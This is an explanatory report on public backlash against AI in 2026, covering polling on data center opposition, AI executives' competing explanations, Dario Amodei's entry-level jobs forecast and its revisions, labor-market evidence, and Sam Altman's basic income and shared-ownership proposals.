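# How AI lab leaders have warned of and responded to public backlash

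## Public opposition to AI and how company leaders explain it

In 2026, opposition to artificial intelligence (AI) became an organized force in American politics. Its main target is the data center, a large building full of computers that train and run AI models. Data centers take up land, use a lot of electricity and need water for cooling. By the summer, people were protesting against new ones in dozens of states. "Backlash" covers these protests, hostile polls, blocked projects, votes, laws and, at the extreme, threats and violence.

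The dispute centers on two companies and their chief executives. Dario Amodei co-founded and runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Sam Altman runs OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Both men have warned that AI may do serious harm, most famously in Amodei's May 2025 forecast about entry-level office jobs, and both have offered ideas for reducing the harm. They and their critics disagree about why so many people dislike AI. The reason matters because executives should talk differently if they frightened the public, but doing so will not help much if people resent noise and higher bills.

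### The scale of the opposition

Gallup first asked Americans about data centers in March 2026. Its report *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, published that May, found that 71% of adults opposed building one in their area and 48% strongly opposed it, while barely a quarter were in favor. The results can be compared with opposition to nuclear power plants because Gallup copied the wording from its long-running question about them. In the same survey, 53% opposed a nuclear plant nearby, and that figure has never exceeded 63% since Gallup began asking in 2001.

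In April Gallup asked members of its web panel to explain in their own words why they supported or opposed data centers. Half of the opponents mentioned the resources that data centers use, with water and energy at 18% each, and 16% mentioned pollution, including noise. About one in five worried about traffic, a growing population or better uses for the land. A similar share mentioned costs, such as higher utility bills or the use of taxpayer funds. Most of the remaining reasons were worries about AI itself. Supporters mostly hoped for economic benefits, and 55% mentioned jobs.

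Gallup has no earlier figure for comparison, so the best measure of change comes from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026). In February and March, 49% of US adults opposed new data centers in their area. Between mid-June and mid-July, 61% did, including majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents. Both figures are lower than Gallup's, probably in part because Annenberg offered a middle answer, which a quarter of respondents chose in the summer.

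Later polls also found that majorities opposed local data center construction. YouGov's *Nearly two-thirds of Americans oppose data center construction in their community* (2026) covers the last days of August. Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction* reported a slightly lower figure on November 23, after midterm elections in which the issue had featured heavily. The pollsters' questions and samples differ, so the lower figure is weak evidence that opposition softened.

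Opinion of AI in general is also negative, but more mixed. In an NBC News poll of 1,000 voters, reported in March by Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026), 26% viewed AI positively, a worse rating than the immigration enforcement agency ICE received. In Annenberg's summer survey, 39% expected AI to harm the country over the next ten years, 18% expected it to help, and 35% expected the good and the harm to balance. By October 21, a majority in one poll called AI bad for society, according to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026). Opinion may have worsened, or the question may just have given people less room to say "both".

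Opposition has already delayed data center projects and probably stopped some. Data Center Watch, which tracks these disputes, counted at least 75 US projects, together worth $130 billion, that opponents blocked or delayed in the first quarter of 2026. It also counted 833 opposition groups in 49 states, double the earlier number. Platformer, a technology newsletter, reported these figures in its column *Why the tech industry can't keep up with the AI backlash*. The $130 billion doesn't measure lost investment, because it includes delayed projects that may still be built.

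### Why the companies need consent

County and city governments decide whether an AI company's data center gets its permits, and state lawmakers are better placed than members of Congress to pause approvals, according to Axios' *AI's populist moment* (2026). A utility also has to connect the site to the grid, and state regulators generally oversee its rates. By the time of Annenberg's summer survey, New York and Texas, which have very different politics, had both paused permits for large data centers.

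The federal government can restrict the models themselves. In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from serving its most capable models to foreign nationals, after a report that someone had got around the models' safeguards. Platformer reported that Anthropic switched the models off for all users until the department relented. Public opinion did not cause the ban, but the episode illustrates how much a company can lose when officials turn against it.

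Officials answer to voters, and Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, warned in March that "we will be punished" if lawmakers let technology companies ignore people's concerns about data centers, according to Axios' *AI optimism collides with public fear* (2026). The industry is spending heavily on elections. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) reported that one congressional primary in New York City drew more than $15 million in AI-backed money, for and against a candidate who wanted stricter rules. Meta planned to spend $65 million on politics in 2026, partly to support lawmakers who would permit data centers, according to Platformer. Several AI chief executives privately told Axios that they feared a movement to "ban AI" in the run-up to 2028.

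### Rival explanations

Some critics say AI executives brought the opposition on themselves. "They're scaring the bejeezus out of the public," David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, complained in March. The investor Gavin Baker made a similar argument in August on the "All-In" podcast, which Sacks cohosts. He blamed Amodei for feeding the public's negative view of AI, which in turn feeds opposition to data centers (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). Baker thought this was hurting AI companies' business and that the United States could lose its lead in the technology as a result. He proposed that Amodei present AI in a more positive light.

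Baker also passed on a story that Amodei had predicted Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic called this "complete and utter nonsense". Baker then thanked someone for setting the record straight, in a post that Amodei quoted in his reply. He still maintained that people believed the story because it fitted Amodei's public messaging. Sacks has long accused Anthropic of using fear as a business strategy, to win regulation that its competitors could not afford to comply with. Some people who advise executives think the warnings are sincere. Both can be true, since a frightening account of AI's power can be honest and still appeal to investors.

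Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, made a complaint related to Baker's in *The Future is for Everyone*, a Meta essay dated August 10, 2026. He found it surprising that the talk of many AI developers was "so filled with doom", and could not understand why anyone who expected AI to eliminate most jobs would rush to build it. He does not say that gloomy talk caused the public opposition, and he treats job losses and the effects of data centers on their neighbors as real concerns. He proposes to address the fear of concentrated power by giving everyone access to very capable AI. He also proposes "community compacts" for data centers' neighbors, under which a company brings local jobs and money for schools, protects the environment and keeps energy prices from rising.

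His example is Richland Parish, Louisiana, where Meta is building a large data center and where, he writes, teachers received a $50,000 bonus this year out of the extra tax revenue. Platformer pointed to New York Times reporting that the project involved dozens of non-disclosure agreements and up to $10 billion in sales-tax breaks, and that state officials announced the deal before anyone had held a public meeting. A resident could reasonably welcome the bonuses and still feel that the public should have been consulted.

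Others in the industry blame poor communication. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said in April that AI companies "need to do a much better job" of talking about AI (Angelo, 2026). He spoke as industry leaders faced personal attacks, including one on Altman's home. Altman has also said that the industry explained AI's benefits poorly. Unlike Baker's position, this view is that companies need to explain the benefits better, whatever they continue to say about the risks.

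Amodei rejected both diagnoses in a post on X on August 15. He conceded that AI's unpopularity is a serious problem but denied that warnings from him or other AI leaders were the main cause. "I think it is fundamentally a crisis of trust," he wrote (quoted in Willison 2026). He argued that ordinary people do not trust companies, governments or the technology industry, and for decades have suspected them of "cooking up some new way to screw them over". He said a "glitzy marketing campaign" would fail because most people now hear the promise that AI will cure cancer as a deception, and that "the thing that will work is actually curing cancer."

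Dario Amodei thinks the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including Anthropic, is that they "haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world". He also defended his record, pointing to essays in which he discusses the benefits as much as the risks, and blamed social media clips for making him sound gloomier than he is. He intends to keep talking about the risks until there are results to point to. Ma (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* that he believes honesty hurts a company's credibility no more than silence would, and may help it.

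*Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026), an Axios article, gathered complaints from lawmakers of both parties and from White House advisers. Their shared complaint was that AI executives alternate between promising prosperity and warning of doom, sometimes in a single appearance, which makes them a political liability even for their allies. The lawmakers who spoke on the record, however, mostly raised other concerns. Senator John Curtis, a Utah Republican, called the industry out of touch with everyday Americans. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, said that billionaires could not be trusted with decisions about safety. Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, attacked the industry's closeness to President Trump and saw a winning issue for his party. Only the Ohio Republican Bernie Moreno, who had written to Amodei about "panic-inducing commentary", was plainly objecting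 to the warnings. Many of these complaints seem closer to Amodei's crisis of trust than to an objection to inconsistent messages.

The explanation least flattering to the industry is Platformer's, which is that AI is imposing costs on people faster than the companies are dealing with them. Some of the costs fall on neighbors of data centers. Others affect everybody, since data centers are buying most of the world's memory and storage chips and have helped push up the prices of laptops and game consoles. If this explanation is right, the remedy is for the companies to cover these costs.

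### How the explanations fit the evidence

The reasons people gave Gallup fit the last explanation best. Opponents talked about water, power, noise, traffic and bills, which are not the subjects of Amodei's best-known warnings. A poll by the Associated Press and the research center NORC at the University of Chicago found that Americans were more worried about AI's effect on the environment in September 2026 than a year earlier, according to PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026).

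The reasons people give for opposing data centers are imperfect evidence of what caused their opposition, though. Someone who already dislikes AI may find it easier to object to water use at a planning meeting. CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* found in June that few people claim to know a lot about data centers. Some complaints about water have also been exaggerated. Money may also matter less than the companies hope. In Gallup's data, opposition is 78% among people who worry about the environment and 52% among those who do not, a gap of 26 points. The gap is only 8 points between people who do and do not worry about the supply and price of energy. A promise to cover electricity costs addresses the worry about energy but not most of the worry about the environment.

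Between the spring and summer of 2026, opposition to local data centers rose by 12 points in Annenberg's surveys, but views of AI did not worsen. The share expecting AI to harm the country went from 42% to 39%, which is not a significant change, and the share wanting more regulation stayed at 68%. This timing is hard to reconcile with Baker's explanation, because if frightening talk about AI had been driving people to oppose data centers, one would expect their view of AI to darken as well.

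The most alarming warnings also reached a mass audience too late to explain that rise. Millions of people learned only in September that AI researchers routinely estimate the probability of human extinction, after Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation post spread online. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes the panic that followed. Polls on local data centers from before and after that month show no obvious jump in opposition, although they come from different firms and could easily miss a small one.

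The warnings may still have helped to make opinion as negative as it already was by the spring of 2026, particularly about work. Employment was among the worst-rated of the 13 areas Annenberg asked about, with expectations of harm exceeding expectations of benefit by 46 points. But privacy (63 points) and children's safety online (50 points) rated worse, and Americans had reasons besides Amodei's warnings to worry about their jobs, such as employers who blame layoffs on AI. Polls cannot separate these influences. An experiment could, by showing a warning to a randomly chosen half of a sample and comparing the two halves' answers, but none of these surveys did that. Based on the polls alone, Baker's charge is unproven for attitudes to AI in general and looks mistaken for the 2026 surge in opposition to data centers.

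The decades-old distrust that Amodei cites cannot by itself explain a 12-point change in four months, though it may explain why people were so ready to assume the worst when a data center came to their area. His remedy is also less certain to work than he suggests. Medical research is the only area in which Annenberg's respondents expect AI to do more good than harm, by 57% to 16%. A majority therefore already believes some version of the promise that Amodei thinks people dismiss as deceptive, yet most people still oppose data centers.

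Using AI does not seem to change opposition to local data centers either. Among the heaviest users, 60% opposed one, compared with 64% of people who had not used AI in the past month. The two groups differed more on AI itself, which 29% of the heaviest users and 54% of nonusers expected to harm the country. That gap persists after adjusting for party, age, education and other traits, but people who like AI probably also use it more, so the direction of cause is unclear. Better products or a medical breakthrough might well improve AI's reputation, but there is little evidence that either would get a data center built.

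### Private planning for a "revolt"

Leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies have been privately working through scenarios for a public and political revolt after an AI catastrophe, Curi (2026) reported in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Axios, October 9). They think the most likely catastrophe is a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many industry insiders told Curi that they expected a major event within six to twelve months.

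The Axios report relies mostly on unnamed sources. OpenAI confirmed only that its teams hold preparedness exercises covering a range of scenarios, and said it does not treat these as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. "Revolt" is Axios's word. No executive uses it on the record, and the article gives no sign that the companies are preparing for an armed uprising. The planners mainly foresee a legislative response, in which Democrats, strengthened by the midterms, would move quickly to shut AI down. The obstacles would be the economy's dependence on the AI buildout and the models that anyone can already download. The executives think new regulation has no chance for now. They are putting most of their effort into educating members of Congress, to influence the laws that Congress would turn to after a disaster.

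## Amodei's warning about entry-level jobs and how it has changed

Amodei's best-known warning appeared on May 28, 2025, in an interview with the news site Axios for *Behind the Curtain*. He said AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. These jobs are first or junior office jobs in fields such as law, finance, consulting and software. The reporters paraphrased his figures, but Amodei later repeated the jobs claim in his own words. He also described a possible future in which medicine has cured cancer, the economy grows 10% a year, "and 20% of people don't have jobs."

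Axios described how Amodei and others expected this to happen. AI companies keep improving their models until they match or beat people at more and more tasks. The US government says little, because it fears losing ground to China or alarming workers, and most Americans pay little attention. Then, "almost overnight", employers notice how much they could save. They stop creating new positions or refilling vacant ones, and then replace existing staff with agents, AI systems that work on their own. If this is right, a drop in hiring should come before layoffs.

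At the time, people mostly used AI models to help do their jobs. Amodei expected companies to move toward having AI do the whole job, in "as little as a couple of years or less". He said AI companies have "a duty and an obligation to be honest about what is coming", and that most workers were unaware of it. "The first step is warn," he told Axios, and he thought a successful warning alone would leave workers slightly better off.

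The article also listed ways to prepare, which Axios gathered from Anthropic and others working on the problem. Amodei had already created the Anthropic Economic Index, which publishes data on how people in different occupations use Claude. He hoped other companies would release similar data to give policymakers a fuller picture. Other ideas were to teach workers to use AI as an aid, which might slow job losses, and to brief members of Congress, perhaps through a joint committee on AI.

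Amodei suggested sharing the gains through a "token tax". Each time someone used a model and the AI company made money, perhaps 3% of that revenue would go to the government to redistribute. "Obviously, that's not in my economic interest," he said. Axios wrote that the tax could raise trillions of dollars if AI advanced as he expected.

### Two illustrative sums

The interview does not include figures for how many jobs the forecast involves or how much revenue the tax would need to raise. The two sums here are rough illustrations, and neither comes from Amodei.

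In November 2026, 6.9 million Americans were unemployed, or 4.0% of the labor force, according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026). That implies a labor force of roughly 170 million. At 10% unemployment, 17 million people would be out of work, about 10 million more than now. At 20%, it would be 34 million, or 27 million more. If losing half of all entry-level office jobs explained the whole increase, there would have to be about 20 million such jobs today for unemployment to reach 10%, and about 54 million for it to reach 20%.

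Fifty-four million is about a third of all employed Americans, which seems far more than the number of entry-level office jobs. The top of Amodei's range therefore makes sense only if many other people lose their jobs too, for example because laid-off workers spend less. The bottom of the range is easier to believe, but it still assumes that everyone who loses a job keeps looking for work without finding any.

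To raise $1 trillion a year, a 3% token tax would need about $33 trillion in annual AI revenue, roughly the output of the US economy. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei imagined AI companies, chipmakers and perhaps application companies together earning about $3 trillion a year. A 3% tax on that would raise $90 billion, or about $3,300 a year for each of 27 million newly unemployed people. That could pay for some retraining, but it could not replace a salary.

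### The January 2026 essay

*The Adolescence of Technology* contains the fullest version of Amodei's argument. He wrote that some readers had misunderstood the 2025 warning as a claim that AI was already displacing jobs, which he agreed was probably not happening. He repeated the forecast that AI could "displace" half of entry-level white-collar jobs in one to five years, but left out the unemployment figures. Elsewhere in the essay he wrote of jobs being "disrupted", which is weaker than Axios's "wipe out" because a disrupted job may survive in a different form.

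Amodei accepted the standard account of how economies adapt to new machines, and used farming as his example. Machines first made farmers better at parts of their work. Later, machines did most of the work, and farmers produced far more by concentrating on the rest. Eventually machines did almost everything, and people moved to factories and then offices. The share of Americans living on farms fell from 90 percent 250 years ago to the low single digits today without mass unemployment.

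Amodei would "bet pretty strongly against" AI following the same path, partly because it is improving faster than people can retrain. It also affects many kinds of office work at once. A graduate who cannot find work in finance would normally try consulting or law, but AI may be shrinking all three fields, and it may also be good at whatever new jobs appear. Amodei thinks AI is overtaking less able workers first, and ability is harder to change than skills. Developers also find the gaps in what a model can do and train the next model to fill them, so people may not keep the tasks that AI cannot yet do.

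Most of this depends on AI continuing to improve quickly and employers adopting it quickly. Amodei conceded that adoption would take years in some places, so he allowed up to five years for the disruption, although he expected AI to be technically able to do most or all jobs much sooner.

### The Jevons argument

Amodei sounded more hopeful on May 5, 2026, at an Anthropic briefing on financial services with JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* that Amodei invoked the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently can raise total demand for it. The economist William Stanley Jevons noticed in the 19th century that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient. Applied to labor, the idea is that if AI makes a lawyer's work cheaper, clients buy more of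 it, and law firms need at least as many lawyers as before. Amodei said that if AI automates 90% of a job, the remaining 10% expands to fill people's time and makes them about ten times as productive.

Whether they keep their jobs depends on demand. Suppose that 100 lawyers handle 100 cases a month. Once AI does 90% of the work on each case, the same lawyers can handle 1,000. If clients want 1,000 cases, all 100 lawyers still have work. If demand only quadruples, to 400 cases, the firms need 40 lawyers, and employment falls to 40% of its old level. In general:

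$$\frac{\text{new employment}}{\text{old employment}} = \frac{\text{growth factor of demand}}{\text{growth factor of output per worker}}$$

The condition gets harder to meet as AI improves. If AI did 99% of the work, demand would have to rise a hundredfold. Demand for some services might rise a lot, since many people who could use a lawyer cannot afford one, but few people need ten times as many tax returns.

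Even if demand rises enough to keep total employment steady, junior staff may be worse off. Lichtenberg gave the example of law firms, where AI can take over the document review done by first-year associates while partners benefit from the extra business. Amodei's 2025 forecast could therefore be right about new lawyers even if the Jevons argument holds for the profession as a whole.

Amodei also cautioned at the briefing that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies and could therefore cause a "big disruption". His January essay had already used the same 90% example for farmers, as a stage that came before farm employment collapsed. In May he gave the hopeful stage more prominence, but he did not say he had abandoned the rest of the argument.

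### The return to lasting job loss

A month later, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that there was "a decent possibility" of significant and enduring job loss despite everyone's efforts. He thought this might be "an intrinsic property of the technology", because AI replicates human cognition so broadly. In a footnote, he warned that the pace of AI might overwhelm the Jevons paradox.

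Amodei asked governments to measure job displacement better and to slow it, for example with tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs. He also proposed wage insurance, which covers part of the lost pay when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job. If AI permanently reduced the demand for labor, he thought many people would need long-term support, possibly through a universal basic income (UBI), a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone.

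The June essay gives no figure like "half" or time frame like "one to five years", so its claim about jobs is much harder to test. But it also describes something worse than a spike in unemployment, which can be temporary.

Anthropic published an Economic Policy Framework with the essay. In it, Anthropic (2026) matched its proposals to the severity of the disruption:

| Unemployment | Main proposals |
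|---|---|
| About 5% | Investment accounts for all Americans, wage insurance, training grants, tax credits for retaining workers |
| About 10% | Longer unemployment insurance, payments for people who have exhausted it, rules to slow displacement |
| Above historical peaks | Long-term income support, paid for by new taxes |

The rules to slow displacement would have to apply to every firm, because a firm that slowed down alone would lose business to its competitors. The token tax now appears only at the most severe level, as one version of a possible levy on AI use. Amodei had called the tax a reasonable solution a year earlier, but Anthropic says it is "not yet ready to advocate" specific policies for that level.

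The framework acknowledges that the evidence for some of its proposals is weak. American research suggests that wage insurance gets more people back to work and can pay for itself, while studies in Canada and Germany were less encouraging. In an announcement with the same title as the essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic committed $200 million to research on such policies and $150 million to a fellowship program for people early in their careers. Platformer reported that the large AI companies are funding a separate $500 million effort that will test wage insurance.

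### What the employment data show

Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote in an essay on X in July 2026 that he had found no significant effect of AI on the US labor market so far. Unemployment was 4.2% in June, there were roughly as many job openings as unemployed people, and employment among people of prime working age was near its highest level in decades. These details come from Lichtenberg's July 2026 Fortune article on the essay.

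In March, *Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026) introduced a measure of "observed exposure", which combines what language models could do in theory with how people actually use them. In July, McCrory updated the analysis with newer government data and found that unemployment had not risen more among workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people use Claude to automate than among other workers. He attributed this to AI's uneven abilities. Claude did not handle every task in any occupation in the Labor Department's database, and people with more expertise got better results from it. He did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably over the following year, but he acknowledged that employers were hiring fewer young people in exposed jobs.

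Occupational unemployment figures are poorly suited to detecting that problem. They generally classify unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who has never had a job isn't counted under any occupation. They also miss a would-be programmer working in a café, who counts as employed.

Payroll records are better for this purpose. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a study led by the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson, uses records from ADP, which processes payroll for many American employers. It follows the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026. The sample contains between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month, and the team's public dashboard covered 4.6 million in June. The study ranks occupations by how many of their tasks language models could help automate, divides them into five groups, and compares employment with its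 level in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

Overall employment in the sample rose by about 6%, and employment in the most exposed group of occupations rose by about 4%. For workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the two exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

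The pattern resembles the early steps Amodei described in the Axios interview. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than laying more of them off. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, which the researchers identified with the Anthropic Economic Index. The index has therefore been useful to outside researchers, although it covers only Claude and Anthropic says that one company's data gives an incomplete picture.

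Brynjolfsson and his coauthors do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for the education each occupation requires, some of the trends began before ChatGPT, and the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo, whose Jevons arguments Amodei had cited in May, attributes young people's difficulties to a job market in which employers neither hire nor fire much, according to Fortune (2026). The Federal Reserve Bank of New York has blamed remote work for much of the recent rise in unemployment among young graduates. The gap the Stanford researchers found remains after they control for remote work and rising interest rates and exclude technology firms. AI is therefore a plausible cause of at least part of the gap, but how much is unknown.

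The decline is still much too slow to match the forecast. Platformer reported in the summer that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in highly exposed jobs was shrinking by 3.8% a year. Halving those jobs between June 2026 and May 2030 would require a decline of about 16% a year. These jobs are only a rough stand-in for entry-level office jobs. Amodei also expected employers to change course suddenly rather than gradually, so a slow start is not strong evidence against his forecast.

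The latest unemployment figures do not show a sudden change. The rate fell to 4.0% in November 2026, even though employers cut 6,000 jobs when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. Rainey (2026) explained in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that the rate fell because people left the labor force, which has shrunk by 1 million in a year. The official rate could leave out some people who gave up looking for work. But even if all 1 million counted as unemployed, the rate would be only about 4.6%.

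Amodei's forecast runs to May 2030, so he could still be right. The fastest version of it has already failed, because unemployment was 4.3% a year after the interview. To reach even 10% by 2030, unemployment would have to depart from every trend in the data so far. McCrory concedes that this could happen if AI begins to automate innovation.

### Hype and softening

Critics accused Amodei of hype from the beginning. Telling employers that AI can replace half of their junior staff is a good way to advertise it, and Axios noted that he gave the interview after a day on stage promoting his company's models. Amodei said that people who think AI companies are exaggerating should ask themselves, "Well, what if they're right?" That possibility is a reason to prepare, but it is not evidence for the forecast. However, Amodei has supported a tax on his own company, and Anthropic's head of economics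 has publicly played down the effects so far. Both facts count somewhat against the charge that the company is interested only in hype.

Atkinson (2025) thought Amodei "should know better". He compared the forecast to a 2013 paper by the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, who estimated that new technologies put 47% of US employment at risk. The comparison is a useful warning against assuming that employers will soon automate whatever they can. But Frey and Osborne estimated which jobs were technically vulnerable and did not forecast unemployment, and in his January essay Amodei at least tries to explain why AI might be different. An economist who doubts the predictions of mass job loss still told Platformer that the United States is badly unprepared for mass unemployment and should start planning.

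After the Jevons remarks, some suspected that Amodei had toned down his message. Lichtenberg suggested that he might have changed his mind because of new evidence, or that the "bloodbath" talk had become too damaging while Anthropic was suing the Pentagon and facing difficult regulators. Amodei may also have had a commercial motive, since the briefing was about selling AI to banks. He has not addressed the suspicion directly, but he wrote in June that he had warned about jobs so that governments and companies could adapt, not because he wanted to be a "prophet of doom".

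Neither of Lichtenberg's explanations fits the June essay well. If Amodei had become more optimistic, or wanted to avoid trouble, he probably would not have raised the prospect of permanent job loss a month later. It seems more likely that he has believed both parts of the argument since at least January and emphasizes different parts to different audiences. That is a less serious charge than changing his forecast for money or political favor, though it would explain some of the complaints in Washington about mixed messages.

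## Altman on public anxiety, basic income and shared ownership

Like Amodei, Sam Altman thinks people have good reason to worry about AI. He has been less specific than Amodei about how many jobs it might destroy and more interested in how the public could own a share of its earnings.

### The attack and the public mood

At 3:45 a.m. on April 10, 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco. It bounced off the house and hurt nobody, as Wong reported in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman addresses Molotov cocktail attack on his home*. Police arrested a 20-year-old man, who allegedly also made threats at OpenAI's headquarters. The police did not comment on his motive, but he had recently written that he feared AI would "lead to human extinction", according to Semafor's *Altman links attack to ‘great anxiety’ over AI* (2026).

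Altman published a blog post within hours of the attack. It included a photo of his husband and child, which he hoped would deter another attacker. He wrote that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified" because society was going through its largest change in a long time, "and perhaps ever". He still expected AI to make the future "unbelievably good", and he asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics" while they argued about it.

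He also wrote that "words have power too," referring to a recent "incendiary article" about him (Business Today, 2026). He did not name it, but the New Yorker had just published a long investigation into whether he could be trusted. An editor at the AI newsletter Transformer objected that he was implying that critical journalism had caused the attack, and Altman said he regretted some of his wording. The suspect reportedly feared human extinction from AI, a fear Altman had helped to make respectable by signing a public statement in May 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

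On a podcast released on August 23, Altman said that AI leaders had not explained the technology's benefits well, according to the Washington Examiner's *Sam Altman says AI industry has ‘not done a very good job’* (2026). He added that some public skepticism of rapid change was probably healthy. He also told Time magazine, "Clearly, people hate data centers—right now, at least," in an interview that Osmonbekov (2026) covered in *‘Clearly, people hate data centers’*. OpenAI still planned to spend $50 billion on computing capacity in 2026, and the executive in charge told Time that "we should have bought a lot more".

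### His view of job losses

Altman has long expected AI to do much of people's work. His 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything* predicted that the price of many kinds of labor would fall toward zero. In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, he expected "whole classes of jobs going away", but thought the world would get rich fast enough to try policies that had never been possible. In February 2026 he accused some employers of "AI washing", or blaming AI for layoffs they would have made anyway, though he thought some of the displacement was real.

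Two months later, Altman warned about bargaining power, telling Axios about a senior Republican who feared that capital would have "way too much leverage" over labor (Angelo, 2026, *Sam Altman's big pitch to fix the big AI mess*). None of these statements includes both a figure and a deadline, as Amodei's does, so it would be hard to prove Altman wrong with employment data. His preferred remedy has changed more since 2021 than his basic forecast, which seems to have stayed much the same.

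### The basic income trial

Altman's first remedy was universal basic income. He put $14 million into a trial of unconditional cash payments run by OpenResearch, a nonprofit he had helped start. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues reported the trial's effects on work in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024).

The researchers recruited 3,000 low-income adults aged 21 to 40 in Texas and Illinois, and randomly assigned 1,000 of them to receive $1,000 a month for three years from late 2020. The other 2,000, the control group, received $50 a month, which gave them a reason to keep answering surveys.

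The employment rate of people who received $1,000 a month was 2 percentage points lower than the control group's, and they worked 1.3 to 1.4 fewer hours a week. Their partners cut their hours by a similar amount. Excluding the payments, recipients' own income was about $1,500 a year lower. Since they received $11,400 a year more in payments than the control group, they were still about $9,900 better off, before counting their partners' lost earnings. They spent most of the extra time on leisure and did not get better jobs. A companion health study found that stress and food insecurity fell in the first year, but the improvement faded.

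These results are disappointing for anyone who hoped that cash would help people retrain or find better work. They are less informative about a world in which AI has taken the jobs, because the recipients lived in an economy with plenty of work and the payment supplemented their wages. If jobs were scarce, it would matter much less that some people chose to work fewer hours. The trial also could not test the taxes that a national program would need, or what would happen to prices if everyone got the money.

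### From cash to ownership

In May 2024 Altman suggested that the future might look more like "universal basic compute" than universal basic income (UBI). Everyone would get a share of the computing capacity that runs a future AI model, which they could use, sell or donate, for example to cancer research. In April 2026 he said he no longer believed in UBI as much as he once had, and that he preferred collective ownership.

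If AI moves income from workers to shareholders, a public shareholding becomes more valuable just as wages become less reliable. This gives ownership one clear advantage over a fixed payment, which does not grow with AI profits unless lawmakers raise it.

Altman had already proposed a version of this idea in a 2021 essay, which described an American Equity Fund that would pay every adult a yearly dividend. Large companies would give the fund shares worth 2.5% of their market value every year, and landowners would pay a 2.5% tax on the value of their land. That plan was much more specific than the one OpenAI published five years later.

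### OpenAI's industrial policy paper

On April 6, 2026, four days before the attack, OpenAI released *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, a 13-page paper with 20 policy ideas. Four of them are about sharing AI's gains or protecting workers' incomes.

| Idea | Who would pay | Who would benefit | Left undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public wealth fund | Unclear; governments and AI companies would work out how to start it | Every citizen | Size, contributions, management, payouts |
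| Taxes on capital and automated labor | Investors with large capital gains, companies, perhaps employers that automate | People who rely on public programs | Rates, and what counts as automated labor |
| Automatic safety nets | Presumably taxpayers | Displaced workers | Triggers, size of payments, funding |
| Four-day-week trials | Employers, if output falls | Employees of the firms that take part | Which firms, and who covers any loss |

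Payroll taxes support programs such as Social Security, so if AI shifts income from wages to profits, the government collects less just as more people need help. To address this, OpenAI suggested relying more on taxes on capital gains "at the top", corporate income or lasting profits from AI, and exploring taxes on automated labor. Amodei also favors taxing capital gains or "relevant companies", in his case to pay for a UBI, according to Fortune (2026).

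OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* proposes safety nets that would expand automatically, without a new vote in Congress, once disruption from AI passed a set threshold. People would then get cash, training or wage insurance. This could be much faster than waiting for legislation, but a lot depends on the threshold. A trigger based on national unemployment would not be active today, even though young people's employment has dropped in jobs exposed to AI. To detect that drop, the trigger would have to track hiring by age and occupation.

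OpenAI proposed trials of a 32-hour week "with no loss in pay" that keep output constant, Business Today reported. Cutting the week from 40 hours to 32 without losing output means producing 25% more per hour. If AI makes that possible, employers lose nothing compared with today, though they give up the extra profit they could have made by keeping the 40-hour week. OpenAI hoped firms would make the change permanent but proposed nothing that would require them to.

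The paper retains a weaker form of basic compute, as a "Right to AI". According to The Decoder, OpenAI compared access to AI to literacy or electricity and wanted it to be affordable and widespread. Cheap access is useful, but it is not an asset that people can sell, and it would also bring OpenAI more users.

### The 5% stake

The wealth fund became more concrete in July, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was in early talks about giving 5% of its shares to a government fund, and that executives had suggested other leading AI companies do the same. NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Reportedly in Talks to Give Trump Administration 5% Stake* (2026) put the stake at $42.6 billion, based on OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion. The plan would probably need an act of Congress, and it was unclear whether OpenAI's rivals supported it.

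The model for this is the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests some of the state's oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend. But that fund has more than $80 billion invested for about 740,000 people, or over $100,000 each, while OpenAI's stake would come to about $125 per American.

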